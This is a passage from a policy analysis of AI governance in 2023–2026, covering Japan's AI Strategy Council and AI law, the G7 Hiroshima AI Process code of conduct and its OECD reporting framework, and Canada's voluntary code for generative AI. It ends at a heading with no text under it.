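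The section on development capability departed furthest from AI Strategy 2022. The members told the government that its most important task was to provide computing power and data, especially Japanese text. They also wanted it to secure electricity supplies, possibly by using data centres outside the big cities, and create conditions that would attract leading foreign scientists. The private sector would develop the models.

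The reasoning was partly economic. At the first meeting, a member put Japan's trade deficit in information services at 4.7 trillion yen and warned that cloud services alone could bring it close to 10 trillion by 2030. On this view, digitising with foreign products would make Japan poorer. The deficit has since grown. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (2025), an economy ministry presentation on industrial competitiveness and safety, put the digital deficit at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024. But a trade deficit leaves out what companies gain by using the services they import, so it is a weak reason by itself to build a Japanese substitute.

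Another member argued, more convincingly, that a government without inside knowledge of language models might write safety rules that hold back useful work without addressing the real dangers. The member wanted Japan to build at least one model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to learn how such systems work. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, released an open model of about that size in December 2024. It was useful for research but well behind the leading commercial systems of the time.

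### A budget that starts a year late

Japanese ministries submit budget requests in late summer, the cabinet approves a draft in December, parliament votes by the end of March, and spending starts in April. An idea raised at the Council's first meeting in May 2023 would therefore normally receive no money until April 2024. *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a report published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), records members' complaint that this cycle could not keep up with the technology. One member warned that the field would look completely different in the year or two it took to start a state project. Another doubted that a conventional, centrally planned research project was suitable at all.

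The government responded mainly by spending outside the normal budget cycle. In May, Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, told the Council that he would use the previous year's supplementary budget to expand ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI, and to subsidise companies' computing. By 4 August the ministry had approved the first subsidies and chosen Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, to use part of ABCI for about two months. Developers in this programme could reserve 40 to 80 of the machine's nodes, or linked computers, for up to 60 days, according to MEXT's *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024).

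Council members were dissatisfied at the August meeting. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record one member's estimate that Japan's computing power was short by an order of magnitude. Demand for the new capacity already exceeded supply, and a failed training run can force a developer to start again. Before accepting a job in Japan, foreign researchers asked how many GPUs they would have. Another member worried that ministries would label unrelated products as AI to get funding.

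That summer, ministries requested 164.1 billion yen for AI in the fiscal year starting in April 2024, 44 per cent more than the year before. About 72.8 billion of this was for generative AI, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the requests. The ministries requested 56.8 billion yen to strengthen AI development, including 4.05 billion for high-quality data. In the final budget, the Cabinet Office listed 37.7 billion for development and 2.07 billion for data, much of it Japanese text for training language models. Ministries may have funded some of the difference earlier, through the government's economic package of November 2023, which also covered computing, foundation models and Japanese-language data.

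The final budget also assigned 13.4 billion yen to "computing resources", but this figure is misleading because all of it went to three programmes to develop faster or more energy-efficient chips, computers and components. These may help Japan in the 2030s, but companies training models in 2024 needed GPUs, and most of the money for those came from supplementary budgets. In February 2024 the economy ministry also started GENIAC, a programme that helps developers pay for computing, find specialised data and share what they learn.

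AI spending later rose much faster. The regular AI budget grew from 196.9 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 502.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Another Cabinet Office summary shows that the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 added 438 billion yen, up from 165.3 billion the year before. Both totals include top-ups to government funds, which can usually spend over several years. Officials have therefore found ways around the budget cycle that council members complained about, but developers cannot plan on supplementary budgets because they depend on a political decision each year.

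The main purpose of the funding is now to develop foundation models that work with several kinds of data, for robots and other "physical AI". A new programme for this receives 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 budget. Japan is strong in factory robots and has industrial data that American AI companies lack, so this field is more promising for it than chatbots. But it is behind in some of the newest machines, such as humanoid robots. A table of these in a presentation by Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) lists five from the United States, three from China, one from Norway and none from Japan.

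### Copyright and training data

Japan already had one of the world's most permissive rules on training data. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed developers to copy works for data analysis, including AI training, without the owners' permission, even for commercial purposes. The exception does not apply if part of the aim is to enjoy the work itself, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The normal rules still apply to what a model produces, so a user who publishes or sells a generated image may infringe copyright, in some cases criminally, if the image resembles and derives from an existing work.

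The Council did not propose changing the law. One member called it well balanced, and another thought its approach was right in principle. But members said that creators were uneasy about AI and that some Japanese developers were unsure what they could use. One member feared that foreign companies would train on Japanese comics and animation while domestic companies held back out of consideration for the artists. Another suggested discussing a way to pay content owners, but noted that Japan's existing compensation schemes had problems.

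The artists mainly object that a model can learn from their work and then compete with them without copying any particular picture closely enough to infringe. The copyright exception was partly a response to search engines and other software that analyse works without replacing them, but generative AI can both analyse works and replace them. Supporters reply that copyright protects an artist's works but not their style, which other artists have always been free to imitate.

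Tightening Japan's copyright exception would also have helped artists less than they might expect. Copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, so a company training its models in California is mainly subject to American law. A stricter rule would have restricted developers in Japan first. The exception gave Japanese developers little advantage in 2023 because they lacked the computing power to make full use of it.

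In March 2024 advisers to the Agency for Cultural Affairs interpreted the law's exception as not covering a developer who trains a model to reproduce the expression in a particular creator's works. In October 2025 an association that includes Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training its video model Sora 2 on its members' works without permission. In the basic plan that December, the cabinet promised to promote payments to content holders and to set up a way for them to seek advice. This made paying owners, which one member had suggested less than three years earlier, official policy, but the plan does not explain who would pay or how much.

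### Promotion and regulation after 2023

Kishida described his policy as a balance between promoting and regulating AI, but many observers concluded in 2023 that Japan had chosen promotion over regulation. An unnamed official encouraged this view by telling the Asahi Shimbun, as Sim reported, that Japan was a tortoise overtaking hares stopped by regulation. The 2024 budget gave AI development about 55 times as much as responses to risk, though supporting voluntary rules also costs far less than building computers.

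The government announced an AI Safety Institute the month after the Bletchley summit and launched it in February 2024 under Akiko Murakami, an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan. In April the communications and economy ministries replaced their separate AI guidelines with a single set for businesses. An economy ministry official said in a discussion published by the Japan Economic Foundation that more than a hundred experts had advised on the new guidelines. In the same discussion, Murakami said she preferred guidelines to laws because officials could update them as the technology changed.

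Guidelines work best for large companies that want to comply. Ichikawa points out that they often don't reach smaller companies and that malicious users will ignore them. He still thinks the approach may suit Japan, where companies usually accept such guidance from the government.

For a time in 2024 Japan seemed likely to go further. That February the LDP's AI team outlined a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa argues that the main motive was to avoid foreign criticism that Japan's laws were inadequate. In May officials also recommended rules for large foundation models, and the Council discussed a paper on legislation (Cabinet Office, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2024). But in an interim report in February 2025 the government returned to a lighter approach, according to an analysis republished by The Republic of Agora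 (2025). Donald Trump had just returned to the White House and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing suggests that Japan's interest in binding rules depended heavily on what its allies were doing.

Parliament passed the AI law in May 2025. Its full title in Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), shows that its priority is to promote AI development and use. The law sets out principles, requires a national plan and creates a headquarters to coordinate policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and can give companies guidance and advice, but the law contains no new penalties.

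The 2023 view was therefore right about new binding rules. But privacy, copyright and criminal law still apply to AI, and the government has kept building its ability to test models. In the basic plan, the cabinet promised to double the Safety Institute's staff immediately. Its benchmark was Britain's institute, which had about 200 people and a budget of around £100 million. Japanese officials may eventually learn a lot about a dangerous model, but the AI law does not let them order its developer to withdraw it.

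### The headquarters that replaced the Council

The Council discussed the new law and that year's innovation strategy at its 14th meeting on 2 June 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council* (2025). The law took full effect on 1 September and established the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and which includes every cabinet minister. Minoru Kiuchi became the first minister in charge of AI, as JST's *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025) reported. The headquarters first met on 12 September and takes outside advice from a new Expert Panel on AI Strategy, which has taken over the Council's role.

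The new arrangement separates advice from decisions more clearly. The Council depended on Kishida's promise to use its work, whereas the headquarters is legally required to prepare a national plan and includes the ministers who must carry it out. The cabinet intends to revise the plan about once a year, which helps with the Council members' complaint about speed, although the budget is still set on a separate schedule.

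The ruling LDP remains influential. The basic plan's aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" repeats the subtitle of the party's 2024 white paper. The Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years* reports that in April 2026 the party prepared a proposal to invest 1 trillion yen over five years in AI for science and train more than 3,000 experts, which it wanted included in that summer's revision of the plan. On 7 July the government also decided to create a council to overhaul the laws governing AI. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) links this to an urgent effort to redesign work around AI, so the council's main task will probably be to remove legal obstacles to using the technology.

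## The Hiroshima AI Process, from summit agreement to code of conduct, May to December 2023

In 2023 Japan chaired the G7, a group of rich democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) whose meetings the European Union also attends. While the AI Strategy Council was advising Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at home, his officials were looking for an AI policy that every G7 member could accept, which was difficult because the members disagreed about whether AI needed new laws. By December they had agreed on common principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. At least 44 organisations have since published reports on how they manage the risks of AI, but the OECD, which runs the reporting scheme, does not check the reports for accuracy.

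### The argument over "interoperability"

The G7's digital ministers met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed six themes for the meeting, with data flows between countries first (*Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, 2023). But ChatGPT had made AI the most urgent subject. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the ministers wanted to speed up their discussions on how to govern tools like ChatGPT.

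Common rules were not feasible because the EU was negotiating the binding AI Act, while Japan preferred guidelines and the US Congress had passed no general law on AI. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers therefore called for "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", while accepting in the same sentence that policy instruments could vary between members (quoted in Daily Excelsior, *G7 countries advocate for global AI governance*).

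Interoperability in regulation meant that a company could use the same tests and documents in several countries, whether or not those countries had an AI law. In an action plan published with the declaration, the G7 (2023) promised to support "interoperable tools for trustworthy AI", such as technical standards and methods for checking systems.

The wording let the EU keep its planned law and let Japan and the United States treat voluntary measures as a respectable alternative. But interoperability between a law and a guideline mostly works in one direction, because a company that obeys the law will usually have done most of what the guideline recommends, while one that follows the guideline must still obey the law.

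### From the summit to the code

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. They heard differing views on regulation, according to Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards*, and agreed that ministers would continue the discussion. The leaders told the ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, to discuss generative AI by the end of the year with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. They suggested governance, copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation as topics but did not ask for a code of conduct.

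Officials held their first working meeting on 30 May, nine days after the summit ended. Over the summer the OECD surveyed the G7 governments for a report on generative AI. Disinformation came first among the risks they named, followed by intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. The digital ministers welcomed the report on 7 September and said they would write principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems.

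The leaders published eleven principles and the code on 30 October, less than eight weeks later. Both have the same headings, but the code explains each in more detail. In their statement, the leaders called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year (G7, 2023). They also looked forward to Britain's Bletchley summit, which opened two days later and may be why they moved so quickly.

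The ministers endorsed the complete framework on 1 December, as the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, record, and the leaders did so on 6 December. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists its four parts:

- an analysis of the main risks and opportunities of generative AI, which the OECD's report supplied
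- guiding principles for all "AI actors", which repeat the October principles where they are relevant and add a twelfth, on responsible use
- the code of conduct for developers
- joint projects, for example on ways to show where a piece of content came from

The code matters most in practice because it sets out specific work for developers. The principles for all AI actors have to be very general because they also cover companies that use somebody else's model, and even members of the public.

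### The eleven actions and where they came from

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and lists eleven actions. They are in no obvious order, so the table groups them by purpose. The last column compares them with the eight commitments that seven American companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023.

| Purpose | Action in the code | Similar White House commitment |
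|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | 1. Test systems and reduce risks before and after release | Yes |
| | 2. Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Yes |
| | 6. Protect models and data from theft and insiders | Yes |
| Informing other people | 3. Publish what systems can and cannot do | Yes |
| | 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Yes |
| | 7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content | Yes |
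| Managing the company and its data | 5. Adopt and publish risk management policies | No |
| | 11. Control data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | No |
| Research and wider benefits | 8. Give priority to research on safety and social risks | Yes |
| | 9. Develop AI for problems such as climate change and disease | Yes |
| | 10. Help to develop and use international technical standards | No |

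All eight American commitments have a counterpart in the code, often in nearly the same words, which is too close a match to be a coincidence. In both texts, for instance, developers are to consider how a model could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons, with the qualification that a model's hacking abilities may also be useful for defence. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, said the code built on the White House commitments and would extend them beyond the United States.

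The order of the seven risks that developers should test for also suggests that the officials started from the American text. Weapons and cyberattacks come first and disinformation sixth, although the G7 governments had named disinformation as their main concern that summer. The code does not rank the risks, so the order has no formal effect, but it shows that the American companies had a large influence on a text that Japan sponsored and several middle powers negotiated.

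Much of the rest came from the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which already called for organisations to manage risk at every stage of a system's life, respect human rights and democratic values, and keep track of the data and decisions behind a system. The G7 repeated all of this in the code. The White House commitments specified what developers should test for, which the OECD principles were too broad to do.

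The G7's additions make the code broader than the American commitments. The companies' promise to the White House to test their models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, while the code has no such threshold. The code also includes an action on data quality, privacy and copyright, which the American text barely mentioned and which European and Japanese officials were already dealing with at home. This action is among the code's weakest, since it only "encourages" organisations to put suitable safeguards in place.

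### What testing before release would involve

Under action 1, a company planning to release a model that writes software, for example, should test it in a secure environment at several points, particularly before release. Both its own staff and independent outsiders should test the model, using a combination of methods, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would.

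To examine the cyber risk, the company could have the model attack programs with known flaws and count how many it exploits. An outside firm could then try to get past the model's safeguards. If the model proved useful to an attacker, the company should reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. It should also keep technical records. Under action 3, it should then publish a report that includes details of the tests and the red-teaming results.

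A less careful company could do much less and still say it followed the code. It needs to consider the seven risks only "as appropriate", so it could decide that self-replication is irrelevant to its product. The G7 did not specify how many tests to run, which results are too dangerous, or how much time and access an outside tester needs. The company could publish a few paragraphs without any numbers. It does not have to show its test results to a government or delay the release because of them.

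The code is firmer in one passage, which says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The G7 calls such uses "not acceptable", but the developer decides whether its own system falls into this category.

Loose wording was defensible in 2023 because methods of testing models for dangerous abilities were new, and a detailed list of tests would soon have been out of date. But the loose wording also means that outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken the code.

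### Three uses for one text

The G7 was able to agree on the code because it let jurisdictions implement the actions in their own ways and asked organisations to follow them while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches.

For the EU, the code was a temporary measure. A week after the G7 ministers endorsed the framework, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which made some of the actions in the code compulsory from August 2025.

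Japan did not intend to replace the code with a stricter law, and its ministries included the Hiroshima principles in their guidelines for businesses in April 2024. The code helped Japan defend its light approach at home, because a Japanese company that followed it could tell foreign customers that it met a G7 standard.

The American position was in between. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that President Biden signed an executive order on AI on the day the G7 published the code. The order used an existing law to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary code has outlasted the order, perhaps because it gave a new government little reason to attack it.

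### The reporting framework of 2025

The G7 did not open a register of companies that had adopted the code, so for more than a year outsiders could not easily tell who was following it. Italy took over the presidency in 2024 and hosted a meeting in Trento in March, where the G7 agreed to develop ways of monitoring the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American civil society group. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris.

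The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI content, research and wider benefits. Organisations could take part if their country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's AI principles. This excluded Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are used by companies worldwide.

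The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first 19 organisations, whose reports appeared in April 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as seven Japanese companies, such as NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Less obvious participants included Fayston Preparatory School in Korea.

At the end of November 2026, the OECD website listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

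| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |

Participation seems to depend heavily on which governments promote the framework. Organisations in Japan, which started the process, submitted the most reports in 2025. French organisations submitted none that year and ten in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of a new version. No organisation based in Britain or Italy has reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy oversaw the framework's development during its presidency. Meta, which signed the White House commitments, has not reported either.

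Organisations have to report at least once a year, but by the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without reporting again. The OECD may remove such organisations from its list of participants under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

### What researchers found in the reports

The OECD published its own study of 20 of the reports in September 2025, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced tests and to pay more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of very capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few regularly used technical tools such as watermarks. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly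 disclosed information in contracts, which the public cannot see.

These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, and the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* presents them as preliminary insights. They help show which practices companies consider respectable, but not how common or effective those practices are in the industry, because the participants were volunteers.

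Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, most of them Japanese, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. They asked why a company would publish such information voluntarily. Some organisations wanted to show governments they were ready for future regulation, and others wrote mainly for business customers, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many said preparing the report had been as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what.

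The most critical study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. It drew on the 24 reports available in late November 2025, interviews, and a survey with 110 replies, some from people who had never taken part in the framework. The survey recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so it does not represent the whole AI community. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail, even though they were probably more interested in AI policy than most.

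The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use). A customer comparing two suppliers may therefore find that one describes its tests of a model and the other its ethics committee.

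Bogen and colleagues also found most of the answers vague and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and they often did not distinguish existing practices from plans. Some of the largest developers, which had the most to report, mainly linked to documents they had already published. One reason for the vagueness was that organisations could answer many of the questions by saying whether they did something, without explaining how.

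The study has some possible conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. The researchers disclosed both. There is little sign that these ties softened their conclusions, which are less favourable to the large companies than the OECD's.

### Whether voluntary reports are worth having

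The reports are open to criticism because they let a company publicise untested claims on the OECD's website. The OECD states there that it does not review or verify the reports, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Its staff check only formal points, such as whether an organisation has answered every question. The OECD can remove an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

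CAIDP, which takes part in the process, made a broader objection in a statement to the G7 in June 2025. It called the first reports a meaningful step, but argued that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights. It asked the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

Defenders of the voluntary format reply that stricter reporting would attract fewer companies. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, several participants objected strongly, arguing that scores would punish companies that admitted weaknesses and reward those that wrote well. Salesforce, which has reported twice, makes a commercial case for reporting in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

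The worry about honesty is sound, because a company has little reason to describe a failed test if a rival will use the failure in advertising. But the two positions conflict, because if customers cannot compare reports, a company with good practices gains little advantage over one that only describes its practices well. The companies' reluctance also does not rule out verification. As Bogen and colleagues suggest, a report could identify which parts an independent auditor has checked, when and with what result, without being scored.

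The record also suggests that an easy format attracts fewer companies than its defenders hope, since a reporting scheme with few demands and modest rewards is easy to ignore. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped develop the questionnaire had completed it by the time of the Brookings study.

It is harder to say whether the code has changed how companies treat their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were publishing safety policies and test results before the framework opened, so their reports mostly gather existing material. The effect may be larger on smaller organisations, which had less to begin with. The best evidence for this is that participants told interviewers that coordination inside their companies had improved. That is believable, but it is an administrative change, and organisations that chose to take part in the framework are likely to speak well of it. Bogen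 and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their practices have changed since they began to report.

### Version 2.0

The OECD responded to several of these criticisms in 2026. It announced a pilot in March and launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and were much less common when the G7 wrote the code. The OECD wanted the simpler format to attract small and medium-sized companies in particular (OECD, 2026).

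More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete a report, but by the end of November fewer than half had one on the website under the new version. France's Mistral AI had pledged but was not yet listed. Some of those missing may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next study.

Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The tick boxes make it possible to count answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, published on 1 December 2026, examined the 31 reports submitted from June to September. It found that 26 of the organisations built or deployed agents, and 20 of these reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data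 and other software that an agent could reach.

That last number is the most informative. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can send payments or change files, so a test of the model alone can miss the main risk. Readers could not easily have found such a gap in the 2025 reports. But tick-box answers are no more verified than written ones, and the OECD still relies on organisations to describe themselves accurately.

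Version 2.0 can also be used to test the interoperability that the ministers promised at Takasaki. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the questions in Version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that 80 per cent of the questions cover the same subjects as the EU rules. Of these, 58 per cent, or about 46 per cent of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the EU requirements.

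Ségerie and Salter call this good news for companies that already comply with EU law, because they can reuse the same evidence in a Hiroshima report. They are right, but this mostly helps companies that have already done the more demanding work. A Japanese company that starts with the Hiroshima report would still have much to do before it could sell a large model in Europe. The interoperability runs mainly from EU compliance to Hiroshima reporting, which requires no concessions from the EU.

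### The Friends Group and its 2026 plan

Japan has also tried to extend the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process's aims. It began with 49 countries and regions (Fortune, 2024), including Australia, Korea and Singapore. A parallel Partners' Community for companies and international organisations followed at the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

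By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members and the Partners' Community 38. Membership is a weak measure of influence, because a government can join without passing a law, spending money or persuading any company to report. Attendance is a slightly better measure. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that 34 of the 66 members took part in the meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, and that nine countries sent ministers.

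The meeting produced an action plan for the year, in which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) promises workshops on the reporting framework, seminars on AI governance and courses that the World Bank and the Japanese communications ministry will run for officials from member countries. Singapore and Japan will compare the code with the AI guide of the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN). Thailand will help host a workshop where governments in the region can test an OECD policy toolkit. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on estimating large-scale risks from the most capable models.

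Some of these projects could be useful, especially for governments with few AI specialists. Others describe work that members were already doing. Autodesk, an American software company, lists principles it has already adopted and free software it has already given to students, and Anthropic lists safety documents it already publishes. The plan is entirely voluntary and sets no target for how many companies should report.

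Its emphasis on spreading the use of AI matches a change in the G7. Under Canada's presidency in June 2025, the leaders launched a plan to help businesses adopt AI and cited the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust in the technology. When the ministers met in Montreal that December, they asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, but did not propose making the code binding.

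The Friends Group has also grown to include countries whose organisations might not be eligible to use the reporting framework. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues counted 13 of these countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Cambodia. Two months later, ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches in Tokyo. Opening the framework to companies from these countries would add little work for OECD staff, since they do not assess what the reports contain.

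## Canada's voluntary code and Australia's consultation, from February 2023

Canada and Australia both meant to pass laws on AI, and in 2023 they used softer measures in the meantime. The Canadian government already had a bill before parliament and added a voluntary code for generative AI in September, a month before the G7 published its own. The Australian government asked experts for a quick report in February and then consulted the public on whether the country needed new rules. Neither country has passed a general AI law since.

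### A bill written before ChatGPT

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. AIDA would have required companies that build, supply or run "high-impact" AI systems to assess the risk of harm or biased results, reduce it, monitor whether their measures worked and publish a plain description of the system. Companies that broke these rules could have faced fines based on their worldwide revenue.

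The bill did not define "high-impact", which the government planned to do later in regulations, along with setting out most of the detail of companies' duties. According to a guide to the bill, summarised by the legal publisher JD Supra, the government would consult on the regulations for six months, draft them over a year and consult on the drafts for three months, and the regulations would take effect three months after that. Even if parliament had passed the bill quickly, companies would have had no binding duties before 2025.

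This design suited a system with one purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants, because officials could judge from that purpose whether the system was high-impact. ChatGPT has many uses, from correcting spelling to answering medical questions, and OpenAI cannot know in advance how each person will use it. The bill was also unclear about each company's duties when one trains a model, a second adapts it and a third runs it for customers.

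In an August 2023 consultation document, Canadian officials promised to regulate generative AI first if the bill passed (Hemmadi, 2023, *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI*). Until then, they wanted companies to follow a voluntary code.

### An unannounced consultation

Champagne had said in June that Canada was working on a joint voluntary code with the United States and the European Union. In August his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), began consulting on a Canadian code. Officials sent AI companies and academics a draft with 13 possible commitments and held two round tables before formally announcing anything. Some people who follow AI policy learned of the consultation from a tweet by Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa.

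Most of the discussion in ISED's consultation took place at seven round tables between 10 August and 15 September. The department also accepted written comments from the public until mid-September, but received only 24 submissions. *What We Heard*, the department's summary of the feedback, describes the consultation as open to the public, which is true only of the written comments. In total, 92 organisations and individuals took part, including Cohere, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, several banks, the actors' union and the federal privacy commissioner's office.

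The final text reflects several of their comments. Some participants said that rules suited to ChatGPT made little sense for a tool used inside one company, and the code has extra duties for systems available to the public. Others could not tell the draft's "deployers" from its "operators", and the code uses "managers" instead. Small firms doubted that they could afford several layers of checks on each system, and this measure now applies only to developers of systems for the public.

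Participants also disagreed about whether the code should cover only frontier systems, in line with American efforts, or all AI. The government kept the code focused on generative systems with general-purpose abilities, which included ChatGPT and many less capable products.

### Six outcomes and four sets of duties

Champagne launched the code on 27 September 2023 at an AI conference in Montreal, and it took effect immediately. In the text of the code, ISED (2023) lists six outcomes that signatories commit to work towards:

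- **Accountability:** organisations understand their role, manage risks and share information with others who need it.
- **Safety:** they assess risks and put protections in place before release.
- **Fairness and equity:** they assess and address unfair effects during both development and use.
- **Transparency:** they publish enough for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to judge whether risks are under control.
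- **Human oversight and monitoring:** they watch how people use a system after release and update it when problems appear.
- **Validity and robustness:** systems work as intended, resist cyberattacks and behave in ways their developers understand.

The code sets out 18 measures for achieving these outcomes. The measures that apply to a signatory depend on whether it develops a system or manages its operation, and on whether the public can use the system.

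| Signatory's role | Measures | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any advanced generative system | 12 | Assess and reduce risks, check training data, test for bias, attack the system to find weaknesses, record incidents |
| Developer of a system available to the public | 16 | The same 12, plus outside audits before release, published limits, a description of training data and a free way to detect the system's output |
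| Manager of any advanced generative system | 5 | Manage and assess risks, share good practice, monitor for harm, make clear that users are dealing with AI |
| Manager of a system available to the public | 6 | The same five, plus cybersecurity |

Under Canada's voluntary code, developers have most of the duties because they control the training data and can change the model. Managers see how people use the model, so their duties include looking for harm and reporting it to the developer. An organisation that does both jobs has both sets of duties.

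### What Cohere promised

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells large language models to businesses, was among the first to sign the code. If it develops a new model for a bank's staff, under the code it should check the quality and possible biases of the training data before delivery, consider how someone might misuse the model, and add safeguards. It should also have testers try to make the model misbehave, compare its performance with recognised benchmarks, and guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training text. Cohere should give the bank guidance on using the model safely and keep a database of incidents reported after delivery.

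If the bank has also signed, as CIBC has, it should assess the risks of its own use and monitor the system. If customers might mistake the system for a human adviser, the bank should tell them clearly that it is AI.

Cohere has four more duties if it opens the same model to the public. The most demanding is to arrange an outside audit before release. The Biden administration's commitments, which Cohere signed too, also included independent testing. Another duty is to give the public a reliable, free way to detect what the model has produced. The code prioritizes images, video and sound, and Hemmadi (2023), in *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*, noted that similar tools for text had failed. Cohere's main product was text, so this duty required little of it at first.

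In March 2024 Cohere let anyone download the weights of its Command R model for non-commercial use. That seems to make the model available to the public, so the code's stricter duties would apply. But the code relies on managers to monitor for harm, and each person who downloads a model becomes its manager without having signed the code.

As with the G7 code, each signatory decides for itself how much testing is enough. The Canadian government did not ask for regular reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Cohere or any other signatory has kept its promises.

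### Who signed and who did not

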